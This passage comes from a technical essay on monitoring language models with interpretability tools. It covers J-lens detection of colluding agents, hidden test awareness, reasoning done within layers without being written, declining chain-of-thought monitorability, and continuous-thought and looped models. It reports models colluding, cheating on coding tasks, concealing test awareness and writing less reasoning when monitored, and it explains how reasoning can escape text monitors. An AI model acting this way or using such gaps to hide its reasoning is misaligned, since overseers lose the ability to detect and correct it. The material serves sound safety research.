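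The researchers read the J-lens of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, just before each agent replied. They checked whether a word suggesting misrepresentation, concealment or remorse was among the top ten tokens in any of 20 middle layers. Such a word appeared for 86 of 100 colluding agents, but also for 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair shared such a word that neither of the other agents had. In 4 of 50 control runs, some pair of agents shared a word in this way.

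A false-alarm rate of 33% is far too high for a monitor. If one agent in 100 were colluding, fewer than 3% of the agents flagged would be colluders. Remorse was a better signal. Words such as "regret" appeared in the readouts of 51 colluders and 3 honest agents, but at the same rate of collusion, only about 15% of flagged agents would be colluders. The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers chose the words from the colluders' readouts. The list includes words as general as "wrong" and "bias".

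The colluding agents had also read instructions to collude, so the J-lens may partly reflect their prompts. The result is closer to detecting prompted lies than trained ones, and it gives little evidence about collusion that arises without instructions.

Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs neither labelled examples nor a word list. It breaks each agent's activation into J-lens vectors and looks for two agents that share concepts more strongly with each other than with the other agents. The table gives the average AUROC across four open models.

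| Detector | Main collusion scenarios | Hidden signals in a card game | Scenarios where agents have different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labelled collusion | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.519 |
| J-lens score for 18 suspicious words | 0.745 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

The trained probe outperformed J-PACT in the main scenarios, but J-PACT could be useful where nobody has labelled examples. J-PACT's accuracy was close to chance when agents had different roles, because honest agents in related roles also share concepts that the others lack. Those scenarios also provided only one observation of each agent, and J-PACT's accuracy elsewhere improved with more rounds. In the card game, J-PACT added nothing because the simple word list already separated the colluding runs perfectly.

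The card game also provides evidence that J-lens directions affect behaviour in a model from outside Anthropic. One player counts cards and secretly signals the count through small talk, and another decodes it. When the researchers swapped the "Negative" and "HOT" J-lens components in the receiver, the share of negative hands that it read as hot rose from 2% to 57%. Swapping the components for random pairs of tokens had no such effect. The researchers did not alter the position that produced the answer, so the change must have reached it through attention. But reaching 57% required a swap at 1.25 times normal strength, and an exact swap gave 30%. The swapped words were also the names of the possible answers, so the test doesn't show that the J-lens had found a reasoning step separate from the answer.

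### Misbehaviour that the lens could miss

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour. They warn that a harmful behaviour could become as routine as line wrapping, and that the J-lens could miss a plan if its key concept has no single-token name.

The evidence that practised misbehaviour can escape the J-lens is indirect. Automatic tasks show that the mechanism exists, but none of these audits found a harmful behaviour disappearing from the J-lens with practice. Reinforcement learning gave the coding organism practice at cheating, and deception words became more common in its readout. They became less common after safety training, although some misbehaviour remained on agentic coding tasks. The model may have cheated less, or the J-lens may have become worse at showing its cheating. A direct test would keep training one organism and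 track both its behaviour and its readout. If the misbehaviour stayed constant while the signal faded, that would confirm that practice can hide misbehaviour from the J-lens.

Further evidence about concepts without a single-token name is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model trained to recognize tests without saying so. The researchers used the J-lens at the start of the reply to predict whether the model would later produce a particular marker. Anthropic's readout gave a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. A longer list of words raised it to 0.717, which suggests that the concept affected many words slightly. But the longer list scored only 0.516 on one benchmark, so a longer list is not always enough.

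The J-lens did better on Claude Opus 4.6. Gurnee and colleagues built a score from two words, "fictional" and "simulation", measured against 100 unrelated words. With an AUROC of 0.853, it picked out the positions where natural language autoencoders had indicated unspoken awareness of a test. When the researchers rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all of them. However, the autoencoders are unreliable, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

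Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated auditing agent, which had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The agent did about as well as one with a natural language autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on the other two. In one of those two, the model had information that even numbers earned a reward, and it answered 42 when the user asked for an odd number. The J-lens showed "reward", but the agent could not tell whether the model was representing that it had achieved a hidden goal, because that idea takes a sentence to express rather than a single word.

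The other transcript contained the unexpected Russian reply, and the autoencoder's descriptions had identified the user as Russian from the start of the message. The J-lens showed no tokens specific to Russian until the word "vodka". "Russian" is an ordinary word, so the miss cannot be explained by the concept lacking a name. The test favoured the autoencoder, because its descriptions had helped to set the correct answers and the J-lens agent could read only one layer. The descriptions may also have been wrong about the earliest words, but researchers later found faulty training examples that make it plausible that the model had learned to treat such messages as coming from Russian speakers.

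## Reasoning that the model does not write down

The chain-of-thought judge caught most lies because the model organisms wrote their hidden beliefs into their reasoning. The judge can't catch reasoning that never becomes text. A model can do such reasoning inside a single pass through its layers, or spread it over several positions while it writes about something else. Some newer designs feed internal vectors back into the model without turning them into tokens.

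### How long an unwritten chain can be

If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can compute in one pass. Extra positions let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't raise this limit. Attention reads the previous layer's output, so information that moves to a later position also moves up a layer.

To go further, a model has to send a result back to its input. An ordinary model does this by writing a token, which then passes through all the layers. The table shows the longest possible chain for a model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-8B.

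| How the model reasons | What returns to the input | Longest chain of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one pass | Nothing | 36 |
| Across ten positions, while copying unrelated text | Tokens unrelated to the reasoning | 36 |
| With ten written reasoning tokens | One token at a time | 396 |
| With ten unwritten "continuous thoughts" | One vector at a time | 396 |
| With all layers applied four times | The vector at every position | 144 |

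*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that written reasoning has no fixed length limit but has to pass through a narrow channel. A token from a vocabulary of 152,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a vector with 4,096 coordinates, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A model uses far less than that in practice, but a vector fed back into the model can still carry much more than a token. A text monitor can read all of the tokens but none of the vector.

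### An arithmetic chain inside one pass

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The model has to add 4 and 17 to make 21, double that to make 42, and add 7, but it wrote none of these steps. The researchers applied the J-lens at the last position of the prompt and tracked the rank of each number through the layers.

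None of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose through the ranking together and separated at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 did so about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. A high rank alone doesn't show that the model has finished computing a number, since 49 was already rising before 42 reached the top.

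The position of 49 is weak evidence because the J-lens shows the next token in the final layers whatever the task. The order of 21 and 42 is more informative. The researchers checked it with activation patching and found that each value mattered for the computation at the depths where the lens showed it.

The 8% gap allows a rough estimate of how many reasoning steps fit into one pass. The J-lens shows intermediate concepts between about 38% and 92% of the depth, which would leave room for about seven steps of that length. But the researchers generally sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4% apart, so the true gap could be between 4% and 12%, which would leave room for four to thirteen steps. Other kinds of steps may also take more or less depth than doubling a number.

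Arithmetic suits a vocabulary readout in Claude, because Claude has single tokens for 21 and 42. Gemma4-12B writes numbers one digit at a time, so it would have J-lens vectors only for the separate digits. The same calculation in that model could appear as an unordered mixture of 1, 2 and 4.

### Working on one thing while writing another

In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. They applied the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". The readout showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the rest of "crookedly". Someone reading the output would have seen only the copied sentence.

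The researchers repeated the test with many expressions and counted a success whenever the target became the J-lens's top token at any layer and position. Without the instruction, this almost never happened. With it, the target appeared in a substantial share of trials, and the share tended to rise with model size. When they told the model to ignore the expression, the target appeared less often, but still more often than when they didn't mention the expression at all.

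The readout from "crookedly" comes from one position, so it doesn't show whether the model calculated nine there or copied it from an earlier position. Other evidence shows that attention carries unwritten concepts forward. When the researchers turned off the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space contents, only 67% of the J-lens's top 25 tokens remained in the most affected middle layers, compared with 86% when they turned off random heads. Turning off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at just 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Much of what these heads carry therefore has little immediate effect on the output, and a monitor that read only the next-token scores would barely detect whether they were working.

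Each position seems to hold only a few unrelated concepts at a time. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had already read were among the top 25 J-lens tokens at any given comma, counting all the middle layers together. A single layer held only one or two. Many more words appeared when they were related. With an 80-word list from one category, nearly all the words appeared after the model had read the first few.

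Claude could represent two concepts at the same token position when asked, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while representing another concept. These limits apply to each position separately, and the model can use attention to retrieve what it computed at earlier positions. A monitor would therefore have to read many positions as well as many layers to follow a long piece of unwritten reasoning.

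### Maths with and without written steps

If written reasoning replaces work the model would otherwise do internally, removing the J-space should do less harm when the model writes out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, using the same kind of removal as in their other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning.

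The researchers' explanation is that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. For example, to calculate how far someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a model that answers directly has to hold 180 internally until it has multiplied by three, whereas a model that has written "3 × 60 = 180" can read the number from its own text.

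However, the removal method probably exaggerates the difference. It spares the model's ten most likely next tokens, which very likely include "180" just before the model writes it. A model that answers directly is not about to write "180", so the method can remove it. Written reasoning therefore protects intermediate results from removal, in addition to any protection that comes from having them on the page.

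A fairer comparison would use the same list of protected tokens in both conditions. One could also give the model the written steps in the prompt, so that it doesn't have to produce them, and then remove the J-space. If accuracy stayed high, having the steps written out would be enough to explain the result.

Even so, the finding is consistent with a limit on how many dependent steps a model can carry out in one forward pass. To solve a problem that exceeds this limit, an ordinary model has to write some of the steps down, where a text monitor can read them. How much safety this provides depends on how hard a problem has to be before the model needs to write.

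### How much models can now solve without writing

That threshold has risen sharply. A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it when it does something undesirable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

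AISI measured unwritten reasoning by giving models maths problems to solve without written working. It rated each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated at about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it had reached about 6 minutes.

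This is a large increase, but minutes of human work don't translate directly into steps inside a model. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model that recognizes the right approach at once might need only a short chain of reasoning. The result also doesn't show whether Astra does more in each layer, makes better use of the positions in the prompt, or has a design that allows longer chains.

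OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at where such changes come from. It measures monitorability indirectly, by what a model can do without a chain of thought and by how far the model can control what its chain of thought contains (controllability).

OpenAI found that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the network after its initial training on text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts that text:

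perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Text often gives a conclusion without the steps that led to it, and a model can predict the conclusion well only if it works out the steps internally. It therefore makes sense that models that are better at predicting text would also be better at reasoning without writing the steps down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user draganover collects evidence that the two abilities are strongly correlated across models, and argues that every frontier developer should publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

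The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes better unwritten reasoning. Developers lower perplexity with larger networks, more data and better designs, and any of these could improve unwritten reasoning directly. OpenAI found that some changes in architecture do improve it. The distinction matters less for monitoring, because developers have strong reasons to keep making all of these improvements.

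OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the tests used explicit instructions and that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI has separately found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that they are being monitored.

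Both measures are proxies, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when it can. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, provides more direct evidence. On OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's chains of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

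OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had already raised the worry that changes in training, data or scale could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI has no promising replacement for this monitoring yet and does not use other methods that look inside the model, although it is investing more in them.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. This is expected, because a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. But a model may now be able to work out within its layers a plan that it once had to write down, so the range of tasks that require written reasoning is shrinking.

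### Continuous thoughts and looped layers

Ordinary models can lengthen a chain only by producing tokens. Two newer kinds of model remove this restriction.

A continuous-thought model sends its internal state directly back to the input. Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced a well-known version, Coconut, in 2024. After the model has read a question, a marker switches it out of text mode. The model then uses the last-layer vector at the newest position as the input vector for the next position, instead of multiplying it by the unembedding. It repeats this a set number of times before another marker switches it back to text mode. The researchers trained the model on written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with continuous thoughts.

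A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If F is the block and x is the input, each loop computes

h^(r+1) = F(h^(r), x)

and the unembedding reads only the state after the last loop. The model gains depth without needing more weights. The model still writes tokens between passes, so it can have an ordinary chain of thought as well, but each token may follow a much longer unwritten calculation. The Information has reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, as draganover notes. If so, the design might account for some of the jump from 6 minutes to 40.

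### Why fed-back states need not look like words

In an ordinary model, training pushes every last-layer vector towards the unembedding row of the token that came next. A continuous thought has no next token to predict, so this push is missing. The training signal reaches the thought h_k only through the text that the model writes afterwards:

∂loss/∂h_k = Σ_j (∂h_j/∂h_k)ᵀ Σ_t (p_(j,t) − y_(j,t)) w_t

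The first sum runs over the later positions j where the model writes a token, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for the last-layer gradient. Under this formula, training favors thoughts that help the model reach the right answer, whether or not the unembedding can decode them. A concept could therefore survive in a direction that barely affects the unembedding's output, even at the last layer, where training most strongly pushes an ordinary model to align with its vocabulary.

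In the three-coordinate example, suppose the model produces the thought (0, 0, 5), ignoring normalization. The unembedding gives "yes" a probability of 35%, "no" 32% and "maybe" 33%. These are nearly equal, so the thought appears to carry no information about the answer. The model then feeds the vector back in, and the next pass subtracts 0.8 times the third coordinate from the first. The new state is (−4, 0, 5), which gives "no" a probability of 98%, so the thought did determine the answer.

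If the model had been forced to write a token instead, it would have had to pick one of three words, none of which names the concept. Attention could still have carried the concept from the middle layers, but only into later layers, not back to the input.

Some features of these models could still make their unwritten reasoning readable by the unembedding. Developers often start from a model already trained on text, whose first layers expect input vectors that stand for tokens. GPT-2, on which Hao and colleagues built Coconut, also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end. A thought that resembles a token's vector would then be easy both for the first layers to use and for the unembedding to read. In a looped model, developers could vary the number of loops during training, so that the unembedding sometimes reads the state after an early loop and sometimes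 after a later one. This would restore the training pressure to make the state readable as tokens after every loop.

### Reading continuous thoughts

Some evidence suggests that continuous thoughts can resemble words. Hao and colleagues gave Coconut a problem about running three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and passed its first continuous thought through the unembedding. The top tokens included "180" and "9". Both are sensible first steps, since the answer, 540, can be computed as 3 × 180 or 9 × 60. The vector appeared to hold both, whereas a written solution would have had to choose one.

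This is a single example from a small model. Reading a number from a thought doesn't show that the model later used it, or what else the vector contained.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) sets up a more systematic test with CODI, a continuous-thought model. CODI is trained to match the internal state that the same network reaches when it writes out its steps. This match applies only at the point just before the answer, so the continuous thoughts need not resemble the written steps. The model must apply a polynomial repeatedly, using each result as the next input, so the correct intermediate values are known.

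The researchers apply the logit lens at each position, including the continuous thoughts, and track the probability of the correct intermediate value. If the values become readable one after another, the model is probably computing them step by step. If a value appears unusually early, the model may have found a shortcut. A model trained to imitate written steps might not follow them, so the test is useful for checking whether it does, as well as whether the thoughts are readable.

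A low probability would be hard to interpret. The researchers average it over all layers, so a value with a probability of 80% in three of twelve layers and almost none in the others would score only 20%. The logit lens is also the readout most likely to fail if the thoughts are not aligned with the vocabulary. A probe trained on the same positions could show whether the value was absent.

The other two lenses would need changes to work on these models. The tuned lens needs a next token to train on, and a continuous thought has none. Training it on the eventual answer instead would make it more likely to skip the intermediate steps, as it already does in ordinary models. The J-lens's derivatives would have to account for the last-layer vector being fed back as input, which doesn't happen when a model reads ordinary text. In a looped model, each layer would need a separate matrix for each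 loop, because the same layer is further from the output on the first loop than on the last.

One could test whether the model uses what a lens shows by swapping the thoughts between two problems. If the answer changes to match the swapped thought, the model relies on it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have worked it out from the question alone, and the readable numbers would be a by-product. A further test would split each thought into the part that the unembedding reads and the remainder, as Juan and colleagues did with digits. If swapping the remainder alone changes the answer, the thought would contain reasoning that the model uses but the output vocabulary does not show.
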